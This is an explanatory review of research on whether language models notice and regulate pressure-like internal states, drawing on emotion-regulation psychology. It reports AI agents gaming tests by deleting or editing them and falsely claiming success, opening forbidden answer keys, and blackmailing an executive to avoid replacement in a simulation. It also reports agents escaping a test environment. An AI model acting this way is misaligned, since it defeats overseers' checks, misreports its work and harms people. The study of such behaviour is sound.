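# Can language models learn to notice and regulate their own pressure-driven tendencies?

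## What it would mean for a model to regulate itself

A large language model writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Companies increasingly run such models as agents, which write code, run it, read the result and try again over many steps with no person in between. When an agent keeps failing, or when users threaten it or repeatedly reject its work, it sometimes cheats, deceives or breaks a rule it normally follows. Researchers have found internal patterns resembling desperation that contribute to this behavior. People under pressure face similar temptations, but they can sometimes notice their desperation and use that awareness to act differently, which psychologists call emotion regulation. Whether a language model can do anything similar is an empirical question, and much of the work of answering it is defining what would count as success.

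### A test that no honest program can pass

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, and tells it to make the tests pass without editing them. One test requires the answer "yes" for 7, and another requires "no" for the same number. The agent writes a correct function, but the second test fails. It keeps trying, and after eight or nine failures it opens the test file, deletes the failing test and reports that all tests pass.

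In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built many tasks like this from two established sets of programming problems. They had a language model corrupt the tests, either by changing one expected value or by adding a second test that contradicts the first. No honest program can satisfy both the written specification and the corrupted tests, so a model can pass only by cheating. The agents could read and edit the test files and had up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure. They were instructed to stop and explain if a test looked wrong and, in capitals, not to modify the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, which did best in the comparison, still passed 54% of the self-contradictory tasks drawn from real software projects. Anthropic's Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 used more methods, including special-casing the exact input that a test uses and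 redefining "equals" so that every comparison comes out true. This behavior is called reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task.

Allowing repeated submissions raised the cheating rate on these tasks from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat once legitimate means have failed. But this is weak evidence that anything builds up inside an agent as it fails, because ten submissions also give it ten chances to cheat. The benchmark measures only behaviour, and an agent that cheats on the ninth try may simply have run out of permitted options, in which case there is nothing inside it to regulate.

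To regulate itself, a model must have a pressure state, meaning an internal condition that builds as the model fails and makes shortcuts more likely. (The term implies no feeling.) The model then has to notice this state, and noticing it has to cause the model to change course by continuing to try honestly, asking the programmer which test is right, or reporting that the task is impossible.

To notice its own state, a model must detect it by a route that depends on the state itself. If the agent writes on its ninth attempt that it is under strain and ought to stop, it may have inferred this from the eight error messages in its working text, as an outside reader could. That inference might still be useful, but it would fail where it was most needed, when the state is strong and the text looks calm.

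The causal requirement excludes much good behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues let the agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 barely used this option. On a simpler set of contradictory puzzles, replacing a loose instruction with a strict one cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. A developer who wants less cheating should use both methods. Neither result is evidence of self-regulation, though, because a clear instruction or a way to end the run could work just as well on a system with no access to its own states.

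### Measuring and changing what happens inside

Telling these cases apart requires looking inside the model. As a model reads or writes, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which its successive layers update. The activations change with the input, while the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the layers update the activations, stay fixed after training.

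The stages of a language model's training suggest why a coding agent might have something like desperation. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the explanation that Anthropic's researchers favour. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of mostly human writing. Representing emotions helps with prediction, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a novel makes different choices from a calm one. In post-training, developers teach the model to reply as one particular character, a helpful assistant. They cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, and where they have not, the model draws on what it learned about people. Human writing has many examples of people who keep failing as a deadline approaches, so a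 coding agent may draw on them after eight failed attempts.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, for example, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 3 on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to maths problems, all worded calmly. Another 1,500 training examples showed the model catching a mistake that the researchers had planted and correcting it. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation, whereas an instruction in the prompt changes only the activations, and only while it remains in the model's context.

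A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and many concepts turn out to correspond to directions in that space. To find such directions, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. They used 171 emotion words, with 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, which makes 1,200 stories for each emotion. They fed the stories back through the model, recorded the activations from the fiftieth token onwards (by which point the emotion should be apparent), and averaged them. The direction for desperation is then a difference of averages:

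*v*(desperate) = average activation over the desperate stories − average activation over all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common just because they are stories. As a precaution, the researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

A probe measures how strongly the direction *v* is present in the current activations *h* by projecting *h* onto *v*. This gives one number for each token, which is higher when the activations lie further along the desperation direction. Running the probe on the coding agent would show whether the number rises from the first failure to the ninth. A rise would still be only a correlation, because desperate stories may share other features, such as haste or short sentences, and the probe would pick those up too.

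Steering goes further by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model is running, where α sets the strength and a negative α subtracts the direction. If an agent edits the test more often when desperation is added and less often when it is subtracted, the direction is contributing to the behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found this for reward hacking in Claude. Because a push in any direction can disturb a model, a careful experiment also tries a random direction of the same size. Jhaveri and colleagues did this with small pushes in Gemma 3 and found that the desperation direction changed rule-breaking by about as much as the random one, so steering alone gave no evidence of an effect specific to desperation.

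### How people do it

The standard account of emotion regulation in people comes from James Gross, a psychologist at Stanford. *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation* (Gross, 1998) defines it as whatever people do to influence which emotions they have, when they have them, and how they feel and show them. Regulation can range from deliberate to wholly automatic. It is neither good nor bad in itself, since techniques that let a surgeon operate can also help someone dehumanise an enemy.

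Gross's process model groups ways of regulating emotion by when they act. An emotion starts with a situation. The person attends to some aspect of it, gives that aspect a meaning, and only then produces a response in behaviour, experience and body. The person can intervene at five points in this process. Gross (2002), in *Emotion regulation*, illustrates nearly all of them with a student facing an exam, and each of the five has a plausible counterpart in the coding agent.

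| Family of strategy | The student | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Has dinner with a funny friend instead of joining a nervous study group | Declines a task whose tests it cannot check |
| Situation modification | Asks the friend to talk about something other than the exam | Asks the programmer to correct the test |
| Attentional deployment | Counts ceiling tiles when a conversation turns upsetting | Goes back to the specification instead of rereading the error log |
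| Cognitive change | Remembers that "it's only a test" | Treats the failures as information about the test |
| Response modulation | Hides embarrassment after failing | Writes in an even tone while the state and its effects continue |

Later versions of the model put these strategies in a sequence. In *Emotion Regulation* (McRae and Gross, 2020), a person first identifies a need for regulation, then selects a strategy and carries it out. The coding agent would need that first stage too. An agent that readily asks for help when told to may still edit the test because nothing prompted it to ask.

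Most of the experimental work compares two strategies. Reappraisal, a kind of cognitive change, means altering a state by interpreting the situation differently. Suppression, a kind of response modulation, means hiding the state's outward signs. In an experiment that became the model for later studies, Gross (1998), in *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, showed 120 undergraduates a silent 64-second close-up of an arm amputation. Forty just watched, forty were told to think about the film in a detached, technical way so that they felt nothing, and forty were told to behave so that an observer would not know they were feeling anything. Coders who did not know which instructions each student had received rated the students' faces on video, the students rated their own disgust, and sensors recorded their bodily reactions.

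Visible disgust rose least among the suppressors, by 0.35 points, compared with 0.82 among the reappraisers and 2.30 among those who just watched. But the suppressors reported feeling as much disgust as the watchers, while the reappraisers reported less. The suppressors' bodies were also under greater strain. Their finger pulse, which weakens as the nervous system's stress response narrows the blood vessels, dropped by 6.08 units, compared with 3.25 for watchers and 2.70 for reappraisers. Another seven students asked to stop the film. Three were watchers, four were suppressors and none were reappraisers, though with numbers that small the difference could be chance.

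The result is more complicated than textbook summaries suggest. Gross had predicted that reappraisal would also calm the body, but the reappraisers' physiology was similar to the watchers'. The reappraisers had also been told to feel nothing, so they may have reported what the experimenter wanted to hear. Gross later responded to this concern by citing a replication that measured how strongly people startle at a burst of noise, which is difficult to fake. Suppression does reduce positive feelings such as amusement, though not disgust or sadness.

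In later experiments that Gross reviews, suppression also impaired memory. People who kept a straight face while viewing slides remembered less of the spoken information that went with them, whereas people who reappraised remembered as much as anyone. The loss was as large for mild slides as for gruesome ones, so it seems to come from the effort of suppressing rather than the amount of emotion suppressed. Gross guesses that people's silent self-instructions, such as "I need to keep my face still", distract them from the material.

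A researcher who had only the videotapes would have concluded that suppression works best, which is worrying for anyone hoping to train steadier models. A coding agent fine-tuned to write calmly could likewise do very well on every measure of tone while its desperation direction stayed as active as before and it remained just as likely to tamper with the test file. Tests for suppression in models therefore have to draw on more than the model's prose. Reappraisal can also go wrong. Gross warned that unrealistic reappraisals lead people to deny real hazards, such as dangers at work or in a partner. An agent that interprets every failure as a harmless step toward success might never conclude that the test is broken.

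People can get better at regulating their emotions with practice. *Emotion-regulation training reduces distress, changes the brain, team reports* (Yates, 2026) describes a five-week course at the University of Illinois in which college students practised reappraisal and learned to direct their attention to the neutral parts of upsetting pictures. Afterwards they reported less distress than an untrained group and, unprompted, spent less time looking at the upsetting parts. By the end they relied more on attention and less on reappraisal. Some of the improvement in self-reports may come from students expecting to improve, since the comparison group took no course, though the shift in gaze is harder to explain that way.

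### A signal of progress, and what to do with it

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed in 1990 that affect exists to signal progress. In Gross's summary, emotion is the readout of a system that monitors how fast the gap between a goal and reality is closing. Closing it faster than expected produces positive emotion, and closing it more slowly produces negative emotion. Because the rate matters rather than the distance, someone far from a goal but gaining on it quickly should feel fine, while someone one step away but stuck should not. The coding agent is in the second position, since it has only one test left to pass and nine attempts have brought it no closer.

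Jhaveri and colleagues apply this view to language models. After each setback in a long task, a model has to persist, change approach, ask for help, look for a shortcut or give up, and a state that tracks how well the task is going could help it choose. On this view, frustration indicates that an approach is not working. They therefore argue against training such states away altogether. Doing so might remove a useful guide, or it might remove only the expression and leave the underlying disposition harder to detect.

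A rate-of-progress signal does not distinguish honest progress from cheating. For example, deleting the contradictory line closes the gap at once. An agent can use the signal to decide when to change strategy, but something else has to determine which strategy to choose, so a model that notices its frustration could still take it as a reason to cheat.

Gross has a different objection. If emotion is a readout of progress, then people regulate their emotions only as a by-product of working on the task, and the theory explains little about regulation as an aim. This is a real gap in a theory of human emotion, but it matters less for the coding agent, where the main concern is what happens to the test file. An agent that detects the state, reports the contradiction and stops has regulated itself, even if its desperation probe reads as high as ever when it stops.

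Research on metacognition, the study of how people track and manage their own thinking, also distinguishes monitoring from control. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide a thinking system into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which keeps a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow in the other direction. They compare the two to listening and speaking through a telephone handset, which use the same device but can't replace each other. A system can have one without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has full information about a system but no power over it, and another that issues commands without any feedback.

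A coding agent might accurately report that its desperation is rising and then edit the test anyway. Another might be able to reduce its desperation whenever a user asks, but never do so unasked because it can't tell when it needs to. So an experiment showing that models can detect their states is only weak evidence that they can change them, and vice versa. Evidence of regulation has to show that detecting a state triggers the change.

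People often monitor their own mental states poorly. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students who were told to aim for a perfect score studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, then recalled 49%. Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope, an instrument whose distortions are worth studying in their own right, and hold that a system can use even imperfect readings of itself to alter its behaviour. By that standard, a model's readings of its own states can contain errors as long as they are good enough to act on. The students' readings fell short of this, because they led the students to stop studying too early. An agent has the same problem if its readings show nothing wrong on the attempt before it cheats.

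### Whether the comparison with emotion holds

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic use the phrase "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour they found in Claude. These patterns are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion, and internal representations of emotion concepts produce them. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) accept judging emotions by their function but think the Anthropic team's account of those functions is too limited. They say emotions have two functions: interpreting situations flexibly and reorganising how the whole system works in response.

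They think Claude partly succeeds at interpretation, since it picks up the emotional significance of a conversation in context. But the consistency of the vectors troubles them. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and a meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no brain regions consistently and specifically associated with particular emotions. A single, stable pattern for fear therefore looks to them more like knowledge of what the word means than like fear itself.

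This half of their case seems weaker. Averaging over 1,200 stories gives one direction per emotion no matter how much the individual stories vary around it, so finding a single vector does not show that the underlying process is rigid. It is also unclear why a single trained network should show the kind of variation found across many people's brains.

The second half is harder to answer. When a person becomes afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up, and the body prepares to act, and these changes last for a while before fading. Goldenberg and Gross consider them part of the emotion, not consequences of it. They argue that Claude shows nothing comparable, because each pass through the network has the same fixed structure and the emotion vectors influence the output as any other feature of the context does. Sofroniew and colleagues concede some of this. They found no lasting neural activity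 that amounts to an emotional state of the assistant. The representations follow whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, and the model keeps track of emotions over longer stretches by attending to earlier tokens.

A fixed structure does not quite settle the matter, because a model of this type recalculates at every token how much weight to give each earlier part of the text. Strong desperation might well shift that weight, for example from the specification to the error messages. An experiment could test this, and Goldenberg and Gross say that finding such a shift would influence their view. They ask for evidence of sustained changes in attention, processing speed and response across several parts of the system, but they do not require a body. They point out that a crowd under threat can show collective fear even though it has no single body.

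They do not dispute the steering results, in which adding desperation while suppressing calm raised Claude's rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way brought it to zero. They question whether the cause should be called an emotion. For the coding agent, the cause matters more than its name, but the criticism affects what regulation could look like. If no state persists between tokens, calming down once may not be enough, because the eight error messages are still there on the ninth attempt and reading them may bring the desperation straight back.

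None of this depends on whether models feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that models have subjective experience, and Goldenberg and Gross say that a model could have emotions in their sense without conscious feeling. Jhaveri and colleagues go furthest, holding that the states they study exist only insofar as they explain behaviour. A pressure state belongs in the explanation of the coding agent's behaviour if it rises with the failures and makes the agent more likely to edit the test file. Researchers can check both without settling what, if anything, the agent feels.

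## How pressure builds inside a model and leads to shortcuts

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic made both checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the 171 emotion directions they had built from stories the model wrote. They first tested whether the directions followed the meaning of a text and not just its emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user mentions having taken the painkiller Tylenol, and only the number of milligrams changes. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the fear direction became more active just before Claude's reply, and the calm direction became less active.

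The directions also influenced Claude's choices. The researchers offered it pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players from their wins and losses. Adding the "blissful" direction while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. So a direction built from stories about fictional characters can affect the assistant's decisions, as a pressure state would have to do to cause shortcuts.

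### Desperation in Claude

In one case study, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly tight time limit. Its first attempt was correct but too slow. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the desperation direction was weak during this attempt, rose after each failure, and spiked when Claude considered a shortcut. The shortcut was a fast function that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists, so it would not work for lists in general. Claude submitted it, the tests passed, and the desperation direction subsided.

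Steering showed that the direction contributed to the behaviour. Steering towards desperation raised the rate of reward hacking from 5% to 70% across a set of similar tasks, according to figures that Jhaveri and colleagues restate. Steering towards calm lowered the rate.

In the other case study, where steering raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, Claude plays an email assistant called Alex at a simulated company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Activation of the desperation direction spikes as Claude reasons that only seven minutes remain and decides to blackmail the executive, then returns to normal when Claude goes back to sending ordinary emails. The blackmail rates come from an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely behaves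 this way.

Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger led Claude to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting nervousness also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed some hesitation. Reducing every unpleasant state at once would therefore be a poor way to make a model safe.

In the coding tasks, subtracting calm increased cheating about as much as adding desperation did, but the text was very different. With calm subtracted, Claude wrote outbursts in capitals and celebrated when the tests passed. With desperation added, its reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, with no visible emotion. In those cases, anyone who monitored only the transcript would have missed the desperation that was pushing Claude to cheat. Claude resembled the straight-faced students in Gross's film experiment, except that nobody had asked it to hide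 anything. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training models to suppress emotional language could teach them to mask such states.

### How pressure can build without a lasting mood

Desperation rises over many attempts even though the emotion directions are local, tracking only the emotion relevant to the current text. In the blackmail study, the desperation direction first became active while Claude read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. It reflected Alex's situation only later. A monitor that raised an alarm at every high reading would often be responding to another person's situation rather than the model's own.

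A local representation can still reflect earlier context. In one experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user said that a ten-year marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. The difference between the versions mostly disappeared in the network's early layers once the wording matched, but it persisted in the late layers and was especially large just before Claude's reply. Readings taken at that point also predicted the emotional content of the reply better than readings at the end of the user's message did (a correlation of 0.87 versus 0.59).

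Pressure can build because the record of failure that Claude rereads at each step gets longer. If this is right, changing the subject should relieve much of the pressure without any effort by Claude.

Jhaveri and colleagues saw roughly this in Google's Gemma 3. The frustration in Gemma's replies, as rated by a second model, rose with each rejection and fell almost to zero when the user asked an unrelated question about a refrigerator. But when the researchers then gave Gemma a standard mood questionnaire, its scores for negative mood were still raised. Either some of the underlying state persisted after it had mostly stopped showing in the replies, or Gemma inferred from the conversation how someone in its position should answer.

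### A direction for a task that is going badly

Desperation is only one of the states that repeated failure might produce. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general state, which they call task badness. They had three open models write short accounts of people working on 50 everyday tasks, such as debugging software, tuning a piano or training a rescue dog. In some accounts the work advanced. In others, fixes broke something else and old obstacles came back. The models were told not to mention emotion or say how the work was going, so the reader had to infer that from the details. The task-badness direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story. None of the 1,774 stories involved cheating, so the direction could not simply be a cheating detector.

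As a check, the researchers showed each model the output of a failed test, followed by a sentence giving the number of failures so far and how many seconds the test had taken. Raising the number of failures raised the task-badness reading, which levelled off at around ten. Raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect.

The researchers then measured activations along this direction in agents working on ImpossibleBench, where the tests can be passed only by cheating. The clearest results come from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers compared 48 runs in which it tampered with the tests and 48 in which it did not, expressing each reading as a percentage of the overall size of the activations. The average reading rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before the first tampering, but by only 0.2 percentage points over the matching turns in the runs without tampering. The two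 groups separated about five turns before the tampering began.

No particular level triggered the cheating, and 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which the other runs cheated. The change within a run was more informative. When one cheating run was compared with one honest run, the cheating run had the larger rise 77% of the time. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compare this to students in an exam, who start at different levels of distress and don't all cheat at the same level. A monitor should therefore track how much a reading has changed since earlier in the same run, and a model trying to notice its own pressure would need to make a similar comparison.

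The honest runs with high pressure readings are the most interesting for self-regulation because they show that an agent can behave well under as much measured pressure as one that cheats. They don't show why the agent behaved well. It might have detected the pressure and resisted it, or just given more weight to the instruction not to edit the tests.

After Qwen tampered with the tests, the reading fell from a peak of 6.5% to 0.8% by the last three turns, close to the level on solvable tasks. In runs that kept failing without cheating, it was still 5.6% at the end. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe this fall as relief. They worry that if cheating both relieves the pressure and earns a reward during training, then training on very hard tasks could strengthen the habit of cheating under pressure. A simpler explanation for the fall is that the direction tracks how badly a task is going,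 so the reading should drop when the tests pass, even if the agent cheated.

The timing also raises the possibility that part of the rise came from considering a forbidden act rather than from the failures that led up to it. The reading peaked in the turn after the first edit, while Qwen was reasoning about changing files that its instructions had placed off limits. Readings along the directions for guilt, shame and remorse also rose before the cheating.

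### What happens when researchers subtract it

To test whether task badness contributes to cheating, the researchers subtracted the direction while Qwen worked on a task where it normally cheated in 97% of runs. The table gives each dose as a fraction of the overall size of the activations. The last column shows how often Qwen's replies to a failed test pointed out the contradiction in the tests, counting only runs without cheating.

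| Dose | Runs with cheating | Replies that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | not reported |
| −0.125 | 83% | not reported |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At a dose of −0.25, Qwen still identified the contradiction between the tests, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Runs that cheated started doing so at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. Many of the other runs used up their submissions without cheating, so the submission limit may account for some of the drop to 39%. Continuing to submit fixes is also not ideal, because an agent that has found a task to be impossible should say so and stop.

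The 0% in the bottom row is the worst result in the table, because Qwen avoided cheating only by no longer detecting that anything was wrong. In 13 of 20 runs at that dose, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even directly after a message saying it had failed. Common capability tests showed little sign of this problem. Qwen's score on a set of school maths problems dropped by 5.8 points, and it still solved the ordinary version of the same coding task in all 20 attempts. The ordinary version can be solved, so an agent that always believes it has succeeded will often be right.

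In Qwen, the same direction seems to be involved both in the pressure and in registering failure, which matters for any attempt at regulation by researchers or by the model itself. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues say the aim should be a model that notices failure without the pressure that usually comes with it.

Adding the direction instead made Qwen cheat more. On a second task, its cheating rate rose from 41% in unsteered runs to 75% at a dose of +0.125 and 87% at +0.25. Qwen recognised the contradiction as often as it did without steering, but gave up on honest fixes sooner and wrote more about going in circles.

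These doses are much larger than any change that occurred without steering. The natural rise before cheating was about 2.3% of the activations' size, roughly a tenth of the ±0.25 dose. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the smallest steering results imply that a push of that size would change the cheating rate by only about three to six percentage points. That estimate is crude and may be too low, because the researchers steered at one layer while the natural state is present in many. Even so, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues accept that task badness probably accounts for only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

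### Mood and knowledge of the task

The task badness direction might represent an emotion, or it might represent information about the work. To find out, the researchers split it into two perpendicular parts. The mood part is as much of the direction as a combination of 53 emotion directions can reproduce. It points towards desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated, and away from calm. The task part is the remainder, and it resembles a separate direction for impossible tasks. The mood part makes up 34% of the direction's squared length and the task part 66%.

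Subtracting the mood part at a dose of −0.25 lowered cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the task part lowered it to 70%. Subtracting only desperation, the emotion Anthropic studied, lowered it to 64%, so the mood part, a blend of unpleasant emotions, had more effect. The researchers scaled both parts to full length before using them, so the results compare the parts at equal strength and do not show how much each contributes when the whole direction changes. Some of the effect was not specific to pressure, since subtracting nostalgia lowered cheating to 83%, although subtracting a random direction had no effect.

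Other researchers have found signals of progress that seem to have a different function. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. For the first paragraph written after the assistant had discovered the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the word that satisfied the rule from the average activation after it.

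The resulting direction tracks how confident the model is in its current approach. On competition maths problems, the reading dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. The model changed course more often when steered down along this direction, and less often when steered up. A sense that things are going badly can thus help a model by leading it to reconsider its work.

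The signal can also be wrong. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", and the signal rose whenever a model used its preferred word. When they asked for that word in a program's variable names, the model wrote fewer explanatory comments, as it does when researchers steer its confidence up. A model that judged its progress by this signal would be overconfident for a reason unrelated to its work.

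When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt this axis in their larger Qwen model, it had no measurable overlap with task badness. The two may be separate signals, but the rebuilt axis is weak evidence of that, because it detected discoveries of the hidden rule less reliably than the original did and did not distinguish stories of tasks going well from stories of tasks going badly.

A third candidate comes from Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, who trained language models by trial and error in a maze with no emotional content. As Jhaveri and colleagues describe it, this training drew on an axis the models already had for representing how well things are going for them. Steering the models along this axis changed their sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusals of harmless requests at once. Models seem to have several overlapping ways of representing success and failure, and it isn't yet clear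 which of them a model would have to notice to regulate itself.

### Weaker results in other models

The pattern in Qwen held only partly in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Task badness rose with the number of reported failures, as it should. The model then attempted hard programming problems that had honest solutions, with access to a forbidden function that returns the answer. After 23 failures on one problem, it reasoned that it was unable to produce a solution and "might cheat". But task badness was high throughout the runs that cheated and equally high in runs that failed honestly, so the readings reflected that the model was struggling but not whether it would cheat.

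Steering GPT-OSS gave inconclusive results. Subtracting the task badness direction lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but steering with one of two random directions lowered it further, to under 1%. That random direction also tripled the length of the model's output and led it to solve more problems honestly. Under the rule the researchers had set in advance, the reduction in cheating did not count as specific to task badness.

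Google's Gemma 4 31B gave clearer support on ImpossibleBench. Its readings rose before cheating, though less than Qwen's. Subtracting the direction lowered cheating from 42% to 20%, adding it raised cheating to 56%, and a random direction made no significant difference. Steering had no significant effect on a second benchmark, in which the agent wrote reports for a client and a reviewer rejected every one while displaying the location of a competitor's version. The instructions did not clearly forbid opening that file, and Gemma's reasoning showed little sign that it considered this cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness drives cheating only when the model recognises it as cheating. This fits their data, but they proposed it to explain an unexpected result.

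They also suggest that pressure-driven misbehaviour is most likely late in long runs, when an agent keeps failing at its task. They have in mind an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a very difficult cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their evidence comes from three smaller models, so the connection to this incident is a conjecture.

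### Rejection without steering

Steering is artificial, so it matters whether ordinary rejection has similar effects. Jhaveri and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B, without steering or extra training. They wrote 72 scenarios in which a user either rejected the model's answers up to seven times or gave the same number of neutral replies. The model then had an opportunity to misbehave, for example by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, agreeing with a false statement, or opening an answer key it had no permission to read.

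Gemma misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from Gemma opening the answer key, which it did 38 percentage points more often. In one case, it wrote "I have exhausted all logical approaches" and then wrote that it would read the file.

That sentence could express desperation or a sensible conclusion. A model can learn from seven rejections, but not from seven neutral replies, that its methods are not working, so the comparison changes both the pressure and the available information. The probes help a little to separate the two. Among cases with the same number of rejections, stronger readings for frustration and desperation still went with more misbehaviour, and the odds were about 31% higher for each standard deviation. Ratings of how frustrated Gemma's text sounded did not predict misbehaviour. As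 with Claude's composed cheating, the activations contained information that the tone did not.

Two other results limit what this shows. Rejection did not make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic errors, so the effect did not extend to every task. The small pushes along the desperation direction had no specific effect on rule-breaking, although Jhaveri and colleagues consider this only weak evidence against a causal role. Fine-tuning did reduce both the readings and the misbehaviour.

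### Evidence that pressure matters less

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used theories of crime to predict when agents would cheat, and registered their predictions before collecting the data. Five models worked on 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. The agents worked under no pressure, after repeated failure and criticism, or under a threat of shutdown. The odds of cheating were 76% higher under pressure (p = .046). The p-value rose to .093 after the planned correction for testing several predictions, so the prediction failed by the researchers' own standard.

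Combining the results for the two kinds of pressure may have hidden a real effect. Among the three models that cheated, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the rate under the shutdown threat was 67%. Ozer and Nti suggest that models treat an explicit threat as a sign of a test, whereas criticism resembles ordinary work. They made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

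Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar contrast in puzzle games such as Wordle. They hid the solution in a file and planted an exploitable bug in the game's code so they could detect cheating automatically. Some prompts only told the model to win, while others promised reward and punishment or said it would be replaced if it lost. These differences had little effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less under the more stressful prompts. Making the puzzles harder, however, increased cheating for most models and games.

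Together, the two studies suggest that failing at a task matters more than reading a threat. This fits the account in which pressure builds from a growing record of failures, since a threat adds only one sentence to that record. But a harder task also makes cheating more useful, whatever state the model is in. A model can also repeat a shortcut it already knows without being under pressure. When Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier ones, a model that cheated once almost always cheated again.

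The wording of instructions had a much larger effect than pressure did. Ozer and Nti added guidance telling the agent that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and that it should leave the test failing and report the conflict. With this guidance, no model cheated in any of 280 runs, with or without pressure. The five models that cheated without it had done so in 88% of comparable runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not need the guidance. They never cheated in 240 runs, and they reported the contradictory test in 238. Much of the behavior that looks like a response to pressure may therefore be a model's default way of resolving conflicting instructions. Pressure could still lead a model to cheat when the instructions are unclear, and no operator can foresee every conflict.

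Repeating a request can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to strain. In a separate experiment, Ozer and Nti gave seven models a questionnaire about choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later. A sentence telling the model it was under pressure made its answers 2.8 times as impatient in a new conversation and 12.6 times as impatient after the model had already answered once. Ozer and Nti conclude that models take a repeated question as a request for a different answer. Models could take repeated rejections the same way, although a user who rejects an answer is not asking the model to open a forbidden file.

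Directions that predict a model's behaviour may not be useful for controlling it. In independent experiments on two small Gemma models, researchers found directions that separated runs with cheating or blackmail from runs without. Subtracting these directions barely changed how often the models misbehaved. Steering along emotion directions did change the rate, but not consistently. In the smaller model, steering towards calm and confidence together increased cheating on one task and reduced it on another.

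Steered states can also have effects that natural ones lack. Jhaveri and colleagues cite work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg in which steering models along a direction for pain raised the share of choices that harmed the user from 0–4% to 25–75%. Conversations that activated the same direction naturally never led to the harmful choice. The steering results in Claude and Qwen show that a strong enough state can cause cheating, but the rejection results in Gemma 3 are a better guide to how large the effect is in ordinary use.

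### How often current models cheat

When Zhong and colleagues tested models on impossible tasks in 2025, the stronger ones generally cheated more. The newest results show no such simple trend. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The measure covers 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

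OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and the seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures are not comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, where an honest agent can't succeed.

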